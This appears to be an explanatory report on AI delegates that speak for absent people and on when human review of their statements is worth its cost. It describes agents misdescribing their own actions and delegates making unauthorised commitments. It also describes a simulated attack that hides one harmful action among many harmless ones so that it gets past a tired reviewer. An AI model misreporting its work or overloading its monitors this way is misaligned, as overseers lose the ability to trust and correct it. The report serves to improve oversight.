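# Human review of AI systems that speak for people: when approval is needed and why it weakens

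## What it means for an AI system to speak for a person

An AI system speaks for a person when other people take its words as that person's own, even though the person did not say them and may not know about them. The words can be an email, an answer in a chat window, a remark in a meeting or a vote. The usual safeguard is human review, in which someone reads the system's output, before or after it reaches anyone, and accepts or rejects it.

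Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the digital currency issuer Circle, built such a system with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). He fed it his podcast interviews, his public writing and a collection of internal communications. He first used it to help write drafts, then opened it to Circle's more than 1,000 employees, who can now question it before they bring a matter to him. He describes it as available to anyone in the company "who wants to have a dialogue with me". If an employee asks it whether a project is worth pursuing while Allaire is busy elsewhere, the employee may drop the project because of its answer.

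In that exchange, Allaire is the **principal**, the person in whose name the system speaks or acts. The bot is the **delegate**. The employee is the **listener**, anyone who receives the delegate's words and may rely on them. A **reviewer** approves, edits or rejects what the delegate produces. This is often the principal, but it could be a chief of staff. The **mandate** is the set of limits, fixed in advance, on what the delegate may say, reveal or agree to. For instance, Allaire could let the bot discuss strategy he has already published but forbid it to talk about anyone's pay. An **approval step** is a point at which a statement or action waits until a person accepts or rejects it. Allaire was the approval step while the bot only wrote drafts, but employees who talk to it directly can get answers he has never seen.

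Some researchers define "delegate" more narrowly. *AI Delegates with a Dual Focus* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word for a system that can fully represent its user while remaining safe and reliable. This definition is awkward for anyone studying failures, because it excludes systems that fail. A bot that misstates its principal's views is still a delegate as long as listeners think it speaks for the principal.

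An author can read every sentence of a book before readers do, but a chatbot that mimics a person generates new sentences for each caller. Dara Ladjevardian, who runs Delphi, a start-up that makes such chatbots from people's content, compares them to a book or a painting, as another artefact of a mind. The comparison works for the material that goes into the chatbot, but less well for what comes out. When the journalist Sarah Kessler called Lennybot, the Delphi double of the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky, she asked for advice on an imaginary peanut brittle company. Its reply contradicted her view of who her customers were, a question Rachitsky had presumably never considered.

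### Four forms, by distance from the words

The principal is most involved in the wording when the delegate writes a draft and the principal sends it. Zoom Clips, Zoom's tool for recorded video, is a current example. Zoom (2026) explains that a user uploads or types a script, and an avatar with the user's face and voice narrates it. AI may well write the first draft, since it can help with the script by drawing on earlier meetings, but the user can read the script before anyone watches the clip. The Straits Times recounts that the chief marketing officer of Wasabi, a cloud storage company, recently used a video of his avatar to present to a board meeting he could not attend. He could have checked every word beforehand. A video also cannot answer a director's question, which limits both its usefulness and the trouble it can cause.

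When a message is automatic, the principal takes no part in the individual exchange. Allaire's bot works this way once it answers staff, and so does Lennybot, which has about 100 conversations a day. The principal still shapes the answers through the source material and instructions, but does so in advance and for many answers at once.

A live stand-in takes part in a conversation among several people as it happens, so it has to decide when to speak as well as what to say. HeyGen, a maker of AI video avatars, announced one in late 2024. No Jitter, a trade publication, quoted the company's promise that the avatar would join Zoom meetings around the clock and "think, talk, and make decisions, just like you". This is advertising copy and may be exaggerated. A more modest deployment opened in April 2026 in Foundry, an online boot camp at Harvard Business School. Students can bring AI versions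 of professors into a group chat about their start-up ideas, or practise a pitch in front of video avatars that ask follow-up questions. The professors are absent, but the students in the chat don't need any decisions from them.

*Speak for Me* (Khan, Kirstein and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPA, a system that stands in for an absent person in ordinary work meetings. CAPA starts with a profile of the person (role, expertise, manner of speaking) and a briefing that lists points the person might want to make. After each turn, it updates a record of the current topic, the decisions taken, the questions still open, each participant's position, the points already covered and who has the floor. It then chooses whether to speak. If it does, it selects one specific claim or question before phrasing it in the person's style.

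No human takes part in that loop. The briefing is also not a mandate in the sense defined above, because a language model, not the absent person, wrote it from what had happened earlier. The experiments did no harm because they used recordings of 137 meetings about designing a remote control, and no listener acted on what the stand-in said. A company that used the same system in a real meeting would have to add its own limits and reviewer.

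The representative is furthest from the principal. It is a delegate that votes, bargains or accepts terms, and so commits the principal to something. TwinCafe, a recruitment platform, is moving in this direction. *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) describes how a job seeker uploads a résumé, work samples and other documents, and the platform produces a digital twin that recruiters can question about past roles, skills or gaps in employment. For now, the twin counts as an automatic message. But TwinCafe's founder, Ashutosh Garg, envisions recruiters sending their own agents to question the twins, so that a first screening could take place with no person on either side. The twin would not negotiate a salary, but its answers could still decide whether the candidate gets an interview, and the candidate might never learn which answer decided the outcome.

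How willing people are to use an AI delegate depends a good deal on who is listening. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 70 people about 12 everyday tasks and 20 kinds of relationship, and found that they accepted AI delegation least in intimate and personal settings and more in social and professional ones. The survey recorded attitudes in 2024, when few people had a delegate to try, and it asked the people a delegate would speak for. Listeners may feel differently, even at work. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered his AI double for student meetings. It went badly, and he said of the students, "They actually want to meet me."

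### Assistants that only join the meeting

Many AI products that appear in meetings, such as Claude Meetings, which Anthropic launched in November 2026, do not represent anyone. *Introducing Claude Meetings, now in beta* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a product that takes notes, answers questions and builds documents and whiteboards while a team talks. It replies in writing by default, *Anthropic launches Claude Meetings for live video calls* (Sugue, 2026) reports. *Claude can now join work meetings and complete tasks as you talk* (Lacsina) reports that it joins as a visible participant, identifies itself, posts a notice in the chat and leaves if someone from outside the organisation comes in. If it gets a sales figure wrong, the people on the call attribute the mistake to Claude rather than to an absent colleague, and someone who knows the right figure may be there to correct it.

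Zoom's live avatars also fall outside the definition, for a different reason. The person is present and doing the talking, so the avatar needs no mandate to speak for them. According to Zoom's own guide, published in July, the realistic avatar copies the user's expressions and head movements in real time and needs the camera on to do so. A small watermark shows the others that they are looking at an avatar. The guide differs from ChatAI's *Zoom Launches AI Office Suite With Meeting Avatars and Deepfake Detection* (2026), which reported in March that users would soon be able to send a digital version of themselves to meetings they could not attend.

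A single feature can act as both assistant and delegate. In August 2023 Google said that Duet AI, its assistant at the time, would gain an "attend for me" function the following year. Fortune (2023) described the function as delivering the user's message and bringing back a recap. Providing the recap is an assistant's work, while delivering the message is a delegate's, though a limited one because the user supplies the message. Whether a system is a delegate therefore depends on how it is used as much as on the product. For example, an ordinary note-taker becomes a delegate when someone who cannot attend asks it to raise an objection to the budget.

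### Approving, watching and checking afterwards

A person can supervise a delegate in three ways, which differ in when the person looks.

Approval of each act, often called keeping a human in the loop, means that nobody hears a statement until the reviewer accepts it. This gives the most control and takes the most time. Lennybot has 100 conversations a day. If each contained five replies and Rachitsky spent one minute on each reply, he would spend more than eight hours a day approving them, and would do better to answer the questions himself. In a live meeting, the delay can also make a statement come too late. Khan and colleagues gave their stand-in credit for a point only if it came within five turns of when it was needed. A reviewer would have to read, judge and approve the statement within those five turns.

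Watching with the power to stop means that the delegate speaks without waiting for approval, while a reviewer follows along and can interrupt. This keeps the conversation at its normal pace but still takes up the reviewer's attention. Because the reviewer learns of a bad sentence at the same time as everyone else, stopping the delegate can prevent the next mistake but not the first.

In **after-the-fact review**, someone reads the record once the conversation is over and corrects what was wrong. The reviewer can do this at a convenient time, or read only a sample. Whether the correction helps depends on what the listeners did in the meantime.

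As delegates become more capable, their designers tend to move down this list. *I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent* (2025) describes two prototypes of a meeting stand-in. In the first, a person had to choose and trigger each reply from a set of recordings. The second improved on this largely by removing that person. It listened through speech recognition, worked out an answer with a language model and spoke it in a synthetic voice.

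All three arrangements also depend on the reviewer examining the system's output. **Rubber-stamping** is approving something without examining it. **Automation bias** is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion over one's own judgment or contrary evidence.

### Why speech is harder to supervise than file edits

Programmers have a good deal of practice supervising AI agents, mostly agents that edit files. This work suits review because a programmer can compare the old and new versions, run the tests, and restore the old version if the new one fails. An edit usually has no effect on the outside world until someone uses the new file. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as deleting a file with no backup, but a careful team can make most mistakes reversible.

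Speech takes effect when someone hears it. A colleague who learns from the delegate that the principal supports a plan may agree to it a minute later, and others may then build on that agreement. In arguing for live stand-ins, Khan and colleagues say that a recording does not let an absent person intervene while others negotiate the outcome, and that decisions made without the people concerned are hard to reverse. They cite earlier research for these claims, which motivate their system, but did not measure the effects themselves. If they are right, the argument also applies to the stand-in. A decision based on something the principal never meant should be about as hard to reverse as one made without the principal, and perhaps harder, because everyone present believes the principal was consulted.

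A listener still remembers a statement after it is retracted. This hardly matters for a wrong date, but it matters a great deal if the statement disclosed an illness or the lowest price a person would accept. Disclosures are also harder to foresee in conversation. Zhang and colleagues contrast conversation with a flight-booking website, where users enter a passport number because the booking requires it, and so know roughly what they will disclose. In free conversation, the other party can ask about anything, innocently or not, and a mandate written the day before may not cover the question.

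Any competent programmer can test whether a piece of code runs, but a reviewer other than Allaire can confirm the facts in a sentence spoken on his behalf and still not know whether he would have said it. The delegate is no better placed to judge. *I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent* notes that language models often lack the absent person's intentions, history and knowledge of the organisation, which can make what they say inaccurate. Khan and colleagues could measure how often their stand-in made the right point only because the "absent" people had attended the recorded meetings, so their real remarks were available for comparison. When someone is really absent, no such record exists. The only person left to judge is the principal, who was not in the room and may never have formed a view on the question until the delegate answered it.

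## How an AI delegate can misstate an absent person's views

In the simplest design for a meeting delegate, a language model with a long prompt determines both when the delegate speaks and what it says. Hu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a delegate of this kind in *Meeting Delegate*. Before the meeting, the user lists topics of interest and information the delegate may share. During the meeting, the model reads the running transcript and either stays silent or writes a reply, which a speech program can read aloud.

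To test the design, the researchers took transcripts of 61 real project meetings and cut them off at 846 points where a particular participant was about to speak. The model had to supply the missing remark. In about 60% of cases, its reply contained at least one point the person had actually made. For most models, only about 40% of the content matched what the person said. About 30% came from elsewhere in the person's notes, 10% to 30% repeated the earlier conversation, and about 5% had no source.

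The delegates also misjudged when to speak. GPT-4 and GPT-4o replied in 70% to 80% of the cases that called for a reply, and stayed quiet in a similar share of the cases that called for silence. Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed quiet more reliably, but also failed to reply more often when it should have. GPT-4o answered 94.3% of the remarks that clearly called on the person it represented, but only 68% when the researchers replaced that person's name with a similar-sounding one, as when speech-to-text software writes "Jason" for "Jisen".

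The 60% figure probably overstates how well the delegates would do in practice, because GPT-4 wrote their notes from each participant's remarks in the same transcripts. A real user would have to write the notes beforehand, without knowing what would come up. Khan and colleagues tested a prompt-only delegate whose briefing did not draw on the remarks it had to produce. It stayed silent on 51.4% of the occasions when the absent person had a point to make, and recovered only 26.1% of those points. Khan and colleagues designed CAPA mainly to fix these silences.

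### How CAPA decides what to say

A module called the Controller uses CAPA's profile, briefing and running record of the meeting to determine whether CAPA should speak. It runs three checks. The first ranks the points in the briefing by their current relevance, and the second estimates whether someone has already covered them. The third checks whose turn it is to speak and whether another participant is better placed to answer. Khan and colleagues designed CAPA to select a claim before phrasing it so that the wording would not determine the claim.

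CAPA also corrects itself after the fact. Before each decision, it forecasts the next remark, but the Controller never sees this forecast. Once the conversation has moved on, one judge (also a language model) compares the forecast with what people said, and another scores the delegate's decision. A bad forecast suggests that CAPA misread the meeting, while a bad decision after a good forecast suggests that it read the meeting correctly but chose badly. The corrections go into the meeting record and affect later decisions, but they can't undo a remark the delegate has already made.

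In one recorded meeting, a participant asked whether there were lights beneath the remote control's buttons. The delegate was standing in for the user interface designer, whose briefing included a point about where to put the lights. The prompt-only delegate found no cue for the designer in the question and stayed silent. CAPA suggested putting the lights around the buttons or within them. The designer had actually replied, "Yeah, around the buttons, or in the buttons even."

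This impressive match counted as a full success. But CAPA added a reason, that the lights might improve visibility and the user experience, while the designer gave none. CAPA took that reason from the briefing, which a language model had written.

### What the replayed meetings showed

The 137 recorded meetings come from the AMI corpus, a research collection. Khan and colleagues found 1,126 episodes in them where the "absent" person had made a substantive point. CAPA earned credit if it made the same point in time, without inventing anything or repeating what others had settled.

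| Result | Prompt-only delegate | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Made the person's point in time | 26.1% | 52.2% |
| Spoke but earned no credit | 22.5% | 45.3% |
| Stayed silent | 51.4% | 2.5% |
| Hallucination rate | 1.5% | 0.6% |

When they spoke, the two delegates earned credit at about the same rate, roughly 54% of the time. The prompt-only delegate spoke in 48.6% of episodes and earned credit in 26.1%, while CAPA spoke in 97.5% and earned credit in 52.2%. CAPA earned more credit because it spoke more often, but it also made about twice as many uncredited remarks. This is a clear improvement for a principal who mainly worries about being left out, though one more worried about being misquoted might prefer the prompt-only delegate.

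CAPA failed to recover about half of the points, but it misrepresented people less often than that, because not every uncredited remark was wrong. Some came too late, and some lacked a qualification that the person had included. Others made a different point from the briefing, which the person might have been happy to make at another moment.

The judges counted content as hallucinated only if nothing in the profile, the briefing, the meeting record or the earlier conversation supported it. The low hallucination rate could therefore leave out statements that misrepresented the person, for instance because the briefing was wrong or the person had since changed their mind.

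Much of the improvement comes from the meeting record. On a sample of 20 meetings, Khan and colleagues removed the record and the correction step and gave the system the last 50 turns of raw transcript instead. Recovery fell from 50.5% to 28.1%, not far above the prompt-only delegate's rate. CAPA recovered 61.8% of the user interface designer's points but only 43.5% of the project manager's, perhaps because a manager's remarks depend more on what has just happened.

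Replaying a recording makes the task easier in some ways. The conversation continued as it had with the real person present, so a bad remark from CAPA never misled the group. The profile drew on the first 60% of the same meeting, which gave CAPA a long sample of the person discussing the same project. Someone who misses the whole meeting can't provide that. The replay also waited for CAPA, which took 21 seconds on average to respond. About 10 of those seconds were a delay built into the test software, but the other 11 are still a long pause in a conversation.

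The main test used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Khan and colleagues also tried three other models and found that some of the difference was in how the models tend to behave rather than how capable they are. Qwen3.6-27B, a small model from April 2026, stayed silent in 17.8% of episodes, but it hallucinated nothing and rarely strayed off topic. None of the four models is among the strongest available now, and stronger ones would probably do better. CAPA did better on ten meetings of a real research group, where it recovered 73.6% of the points, but that test had only 47 episodes and the confidence interval runs from 61% to 86%.

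### The errors a reviewer has to catch

Suppose Maria, who runs customer support at a software company, can't attend a meeting about whether to release a new version in March. She would accept a March release if the engineers first fixed a fault in the login page. Her delegate could misstate her position in several ways.

An AI delegate could invent a view, such as saying that Maria would rather wait until April when she has never considered April. Researchers at Microsoft have spent three years building "Dittos", stand-ins that each look and sound like a particular person. Their paper, *Dittos* (Cutrell, Tang and colleagues, 2026), reports that these stand-ins have confidently said things the real person never would, and have made up memories. It gives no count, so it is hard to know how common this is.

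Invented views may be hard to spot because they tend to be reasonable. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared the answers of digital twins with those of the people they modelled, and the twins came across as more rational and better informed. The twins' answers also differed less from one another than the people's did, which is a bigger problem when many delegates speak for a group, as in *Habermolt* (2026). The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, so someone with unusual opinions has more reason to check what a delegate says for them.

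April might even be the better date. *Work Agents* (2026) distinguishes professional competence, the quality of the work, from personal fidelity, which is about whose judgment the work represents. A reviewer who asks only whether the delegate's advice is sensible will approve the April remark. To test fidelity separately, *Work Agents* suggests presenting the twin with decisions the real person has also faced and checking whether it does better than an agent that merely knows the person's preferences.

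The delegate could also address the right topic but misstate the person's view on it. For example, it might say that Maria supports a March release but omit her condition about the login page. This is harder to catch than a pure invention because anyone who searched her email would find her supporting March. Khan and colleagues' "incomplete match" is an error of this kind, in which the delegate makes the right claim but leaves out a qualification.

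Or it might disclose something private, such as that Maria is away at a hospital appointment. A ban on all personal information would prevent this, but Zhang and colleagues point out that people often need to reveal something about themselves to get what they want, such as a recommendation letter. In their design, a separate component holds the private facts and releases one only after other components have assessed the relationship, the purpose of the conversation and the risk. They tested it in 100 simulated conversations. In half of them the delegate had a reason to disclose something, and in 24 the other party was trying to extract information.

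The *Meeting Delegate* benchmark attached a condition to each piece of information, stating when the delegate could share it. Removing the conditions hardly changed GPT-4o's scores. This is weak evidence that the conditions are unnecessary, because the scores measured whether a reply was relevant, and a relevant reply can still violate a condition.

A delegate can also make a commitment that the person didn't authorise. Suppose Maria allowed her delegate to discuss staffing, and it promised that two of her team would work on the weekend of the release. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) calls this an authorisation gap, where the system stays within a broad category of permission but goes beyond what the person would have endorsed in that situation. A reviewer has to compare the promise with the mandate, and ask Maria if the mandate lists only "staffing". Checking facts won't reveal the error,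 because a promise isn't true or false in the way that a sales figure is.

The remaining error is omission. The delegate never mentions the login page, the group settles on March, and everyone assumes Maria had no objection.

### Why a transcript does not reveal omissions

If Maria reads the transcript carefully, she can find a view she doesn't hold or a promise she didn't authorise. An omission is harder to notice because there is no text to check. The transcript might show an engineer asking whether anything rules out March, a colleague saying no, and the group moving on. The exchange would look much the same if Maria had nothing to add.

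Khan and colleagues could not tell why the prompt-only delegate had missed so many chances to speak, even with the person's real remarks for comparison, because its silences left "no decision trace". When CAPA stays silent, by contrast, it has rejected particular points, and a reviewer could look through a log of those rejections.

An easier method is to compare the briefing with the transcript and tick off the points that came up. Maria would notice the missing login fault this way if it was in the briefing. But neither the briefing nor a log of rejected points would help with an objection she would have thought of only on hearing the engineers' plan. Raising such objections is one of the main reasons to attend a meeting. In an asynchronous meeting, such as those in *I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent*, the absent person can still raise them later, though by then the others may have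 made plans.

A delegate may give a wrong account of what it did and didn't say. In 10.3% of the user reports analysed in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how AI agents fail the people who use them, the agent had misdescribed its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. These are reports of failures, so 10.3% is not the rate at which agents misreport their work in general. But if a delegate reports that it raised the login fault, Maria still needs to look for the remark in the transcript.

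### Three causes of doubt that look the same

Listeners might catch some of these errors, since they know the principal too. Suppose the delegate says that Maria opposes the March release, and this surprises her colleague Tom. Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) argue in *From Role to Person* that Tom can't tell which of three explanations is right. The delegate's picture of Maria may be incomplete or inaccurate (a schema gap). Tom may not know what Maria thinks about the release (an epistemic gap). Or the language model may have made the statement up, drifted from its role or told Tom what he seemed to want to hear (a model artifact).

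Each explanation calls for a different response. If the cause is a schema gap, someone should correct the delegate's information about Maria. If it is an epistemic gap, the delegate is right and Tom should update his own view of her. A model artifact gives Tom a reason to distrust other things the delegate has said, even where its information about Maria is good.

People usually learn when to trust a tool by finding out when it was wrong. If a navigation app sends a driver down a closed road, the driver sees the mistake and remembers it. Andersson and Elmqvist argue that people can't learn this way with a delegate, because colleagues have no independent access to the absent person's views. This seems too strong, since Tom can ask Maria when she is back. But her answer comes late, and if he has to ask every time, the delegate saves no work. He may also hesitate to ask. Andersson and Elmqvist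 note that doubting a delegate means, to some extent, doubting a colleague, which is socially harder than doubting an ordinary app.

They propose showing where each statement comes from. The delegate would separate what Maria wrote from what it has inferred about her, and name the document when there is one. If it cites a project brief in which she opposed March, Tom can read the brief. This helps less when the brief is out of date, and not at all when Maria has written nothing on the subject. Their argument is also based on design discussions for a system they were still building and have not yet tested on real colleagues.

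### How colleagues treat stand-ins

The evidence so far suggests that listeners trust a stand-in more when it resembles a real person, which may make them less likely to check its important statements. In *Dittos*, Leong, Tang and colleagues (2024) held focus groups with 24 people and then observed 39 people, in ten groups, in meetings with two kinds of agent. Both kinds represented an absent person, but only the Ditto resembled them. The Ditto showed particular promise in creating a sense of presence and trust, and in informing the group's decisions.

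In this Wizard of Oz study, a person behind the scenes operated what appeared to be an automatic system, so it is better evidence of how people respond to a familiar face and voice than of how well an AI system would represent anyone. All the participants also worked at one large technology company. But the finding is still worrying for a reviewer, because looking like Maria doesn't make a delegate more accurate about her. Cutrell and colleagues, some of whom worked on the earlier study, note that people may trust a Ditto more than a generic assistant even when the same AI system generates what both say. *IRL Dittos* (2025) lists a reluctance to challenge AI decisions among the problems with such systems.

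Telling people that they are talking to an AI may not be enough. Cutrell and colleagues observe that a Ditto can work because people forget what it is, so a constant reminder would spoil the effect. Andersson and Elmqvist raise a separate objection: Tom still can't tell from an "AI" label whether he is hearing Maria's stated position or a guess.

In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran six workshops in which 13 managers and 10 workers wrote and discussed stories about AI clones of managers. Participants expected their trust in a clone to depend on how much they already trusted the manager. One manager thought a clone would be more faithful than a human assistant, since it was not "another person who might distort information". But another said a clone would sometimes say things the leader did not want, because nobody can put a lifetime of experience into a knowledge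 base.

The participants were imagining these situations, so the workshops can't show how they would behave with a real clone. One manager feared that a small deviation by the clone could send a team in the wrong direction and waste its meetings if the manager later overruled the clone. Some workers said they would not know whether a message came from the manager or the clone. Several said they would feel unimportant if a manager sent a clone to a one-to-one conversation, and one asked why he should respect a manager who couldn't be bothered to work with him.

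Managers also had limits on what they would accept from a clone. One was comfortable with it explaining things she had already said, but became uneasy when it began "creating new responses".

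## Deciding which statements need approval

Maria might as well attend the meeting herself if she has to approve every sentence her delegate speaks, but without any review, the delegate may agree to something on her behalf that she only learns about days later. Most principals will want to approve only some statements, so they need a way to decide which ones to hold.

### When approval is worth its cost

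Let p be the chance that a statement is wrong, in the sense that Maria would object to it. Let H be the harm a wrong statement does that a later correction cannot undo. If the delegate speaks without approval, the expected lasting harm is p × H. A reviewer who catches a share d of wrong statements (the **detection rate**) reduces this to (1 − d) × p × H, so review prevents d × p × H of harm. If c is the cost of review and delay, prior approval is worth having when

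**d × p × H > c**

H counts only the harm that a correction can't repair, because after-the-fact review handles the rest with less effort. If the delegate gives the wrong number of support tickets and Maria corrects it an hour later, H is close to zero. This assumes that someone will read the record. If nobody will, H has to include all the harm.

The cost c includes the reviewer's time, the time other people spend waiting, and the loss of good statements that the reviewer rejects by mistake or approves too late to be useful.

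The term d is easy to overlook. If a chief of staff reviews a remark about Maria's opinion of a supplier without knowing that opinion, d is close to zero and the approval step is worth almost nothing, however much damage the remark could do. It would be better to send the remark to Maria or to forbid the delegate to discuss suppliers.

### Acting, asking or waiting

The idea behind this rule is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the chance that they wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could then fill in an appointment, ask the user, or do nothing. Horvitz proposed giving each option one value if the user wants the appointment and another if they don't, weighting the two by their probabilities, and choosing the option with the highest expected value.

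Suppose that making an appointment the user wants is worth 1 and making one they don't want is worth 0. Doing nothing is worth 1 if the user wants no appointment, and 0.4 if they want one and have to make it by hand. Asking is worth 0.8 either way because it is a small nuisance. The program should then do nothing if the chance that the user wants the appointment is below 33%, ask if it is between 33% and 80%, and make the appointment if it is higher. If unwanted appointments were more harmful and worth −3, the program should make the appointment without asking only if the chance was above 95%.

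The basic rule compares asking the user with acting without asking, where p is the chance that the user does *not* want the action. Horvitz had no separate term for the chance that the person asked would notice a problem. He hardly needed one, because LookOut asked people about their own immediate wishes, but a reviewer who reads a delegate's statement can miss what is wrong with it.

Horvitz also recommended doing less when unsure. If LookOut could not work out the time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. A delegate can also do less, which is often better than either speaking for the user or asking them. For example, it can say "Maria will confirm the date tomorrow," which needs no approval and commits her to very little. When a user ignored LookOut's question, the program made an apologetic gesture and disappeared rather than treating silence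 as approval.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. Its agent estimates how much each possible question would improve its decision, on average, and asks the best one only if the improvement outweighs the burden on the user. The researchers compared it with agents that ask a fixed number of questions, or that ask until their confidence passes a threshold, on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. A confidence threshold ignores the stakes, and a correct diagnosis in these tests was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal. But the researchers chose the burden of a question themselves, and a real principal's annoyance is harder to quantify.

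### A budget meeting

Suppose Maria's delegate attends a budget meeting, where it relays a status report, agrees to a delivery date, and explains why Ben, who is on Maria's team, is away. All the figures below are invented. The reviewer catches 80% of wrong statements, and each review costs $10 in time and delay.

| Statement | p | H | d × p × H | Hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relays the status report | 10% | $50 | $4 | No |
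| Agrees to the delivery date | 15% | $2,000 | $240 | Yes |
| Explains Ben's absence | 2% | $5,000 | $80 | Yes |

The delegate should be able to give the status report without approval, even though the report is five times as likely to be wrong as the remark about Ben. A mistake in the report matters little once Maria corrects it. But if the delegate tells a room of people that Ben is being treated for depression, no correction will help, and the remark is just as harmful if it is true.

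Rough estimates of these quantities are enough for the rule, which is useful because nobody knows them precisely. The remark about Ben would be worth reviewing even if the chance of a mistake were only 0.25%, and the delivery date would be worth reviewing at 0.63%. The status report would have to be wrong 25% of the time to be worth holding. Maria could be wrong by a factor of two on any one of her estimates and still make the same three decisions.

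For Ben's absence, a **standing rule** takes less effort than review. A standing rule is a decision made once for a whole class of actions (allow, ask or never). Maria can set a rule that the delegate never explains why anyone is away. Little is lost if the delegate just says "Ben isn't available this week", and Maria doesn't have to review the message. Approval makes more sense for the delivery date, because the delegate may need to agree to one, and whether it should depends on the date.

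A reviewer who started with the statements most likely to be wrong would read the status report before the remark about Ben. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a different ranking, which multiplies the chance that an answer is wrong by its impact and by how easily a reviewer could fix it, then divides by the resources needed to review it. They used 720 answers, half of them wrong, and allowed review of 144. Their formula and a ranking by risk alone selected nearly the same number of wrong answers, but about 102 of those selected by the formula could be fixed from the available evidence, compared with about 43 under the risk ranking.

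This benchmark used planted errors and no human reviewers. Although the formula succeeded, it left more wrong content unreviewed than the risk ranking did when errors were weighted by severity. It selected none of the answers that overstated the scope of their evidence for review, because such answers are hard to repair. That would be bad for Maria, since a delegate that drops her condition about the login page makes much the same kind of error. Park and colleagues gave credit only for repairs, but Maria can stop a statement without knowing what should replace it. When someone reviews a delegate, ease of repair should therefore count for less and ease of detection for more.

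### Why reviewing fewer statements can catch more

So far we have treated d as a fixed number, but reviewers with more to read tend to read less carefully. For example, *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) reports that patent examiners with fewer hours per application search less and grant more. We discuss this further in *Why reviewers stop checking*, later in this report.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that Maria's delegates produce 100 statements in a week. Ten are important, with an expected lasting harm (p × H) of $100 each, and the other 90 are routine, at $5 each. Maria reviews the important statements first. Her detection rate starts at 85% and falls by half a percentage point with each statement she reviews.

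| Statements reviewed | Detection rate | Expected harm among them | Harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82.5% | $500 | $413 |
| 10 | 80% | $1,000 | $800 |
| 20 | 75% | $1,050 | $788 |
| 50 | 60% | $1,200 | $720 |
| 100 | 35% | $1,450 | $508 |

Maria catches the most harm by reviewing only the ten important statements. If she reviewed an eleventh, she would catch about $4 of harm in it, but her attention to the other ten would fall slightly and she would miss $5 more there, a net loss even if her time is free. The best number to review would be higher if her detection rate fell more slowly as she reviewed more, or if the routine statements carried more risk.

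Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found the same pattern in a simulation with 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With that number set at 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, and 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions. The pattern follows from the fatigue Turan assumed, so the simulation shows what would happen if people tired this way but isn't evidence that they do.

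Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one harmful action among harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the harmful one past the reviewer 40% of the time. When it sent only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. A supplier could try something similar on Maria's delegate by raising dozens of dull points before the one that matters.

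Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show mathematically that reviewers may have good reason to check less when they are busy. In their model, a reviewer should check a draft only if κ × p × K > θ. Here p is the chance that the draft contains an error, K is the loss from a missed error, κ is how quickly checking removes errors, and θ is the loss from using a little more of the reviewer's time, including the delay to everything else in the queue. This is the basic rule applied to the next minute of review.

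As the queue grows, the chance of error at which a reviewer checks a draft (θ) rises, and more drafts go through unread. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common and this threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer would check a draft with a 20% chance of error in the first case but not in the second, even though risky drafts are more common there. Telling such a reviewer to be more careful won't help much. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when requests exceed it, slowing the system down, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers.

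Several delegates may also compete for the same principal's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) proves that no ranking that scores each agent's question separately is always optimal, because answering one question delays the others. In the paper's model, an agent can search old records while it waits and withdraw its question if it finds the answer. This would save Maria some interruptions, but the model assumes that whatever the agent finds is correct. An old email might be reliable for a printer's specification but not for Maria's view on a March release.

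### From the rule to criteria

A delegate can't stop before each sentence to estimate the harm in dollars, so someone has to turn the rule into features that a person or program can recognise. Six such features are useful.

A statement has a binding effect if it commits the principal to something, and this usually raises H. Whether a statement binds the principal is separate from whether its effects can be reversed. A room booking is a commitment, but Maria can cancel it for free. A casual remark that she distrusts a colleague may do permanent damage without committing her to anything. Revealing private information raises H because listeners can't unlearn it.

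H is also higher when a statement affects third parties, but Maria may underestimate the harm because it falls on someone else. She may not be entitled to accept that harm for them, either. If she approves a statement about Ben's health, she approves it only for herself, and the delegate still needs Ben's consent.

Novelty and the delegate's uncertainty raise p. A statement is novel when the principal has never said anything like it. A program can roughly check for this by requiring the delegate to cite something the principal wrote.

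*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) provides a list to compare these with. The paper is mainly an economic model of whether platforms or users should control AI agents that operate a user's account, but its policy discussion lists the high-risk actions that should need additional confirmation even after the user has authorised the agent.

| Criterion | What it raises | Matching items in *Delegation Rights* |
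|---|---|---|
| Binding effect | H | Legally binding submissions |
| Hard to reverse | H | Irreversible financial transfers; deletion of important data |
| Private information | H | Medical or legal communications, in part |
| Effect on third parties | H | Messages or transactions that materially affect them |
| Novelty | p | None |
| Delegate's uncertainty | p | None |

Their list also includes changes to security settings and account recovery, which seldom come up in a meeting. They deal with privacy mostly through a separate requirement that the agent access only the data its task needs. That requirement helps less in conversation, where a delegate can have legitimate access to a fact and still be wrong to mention it.

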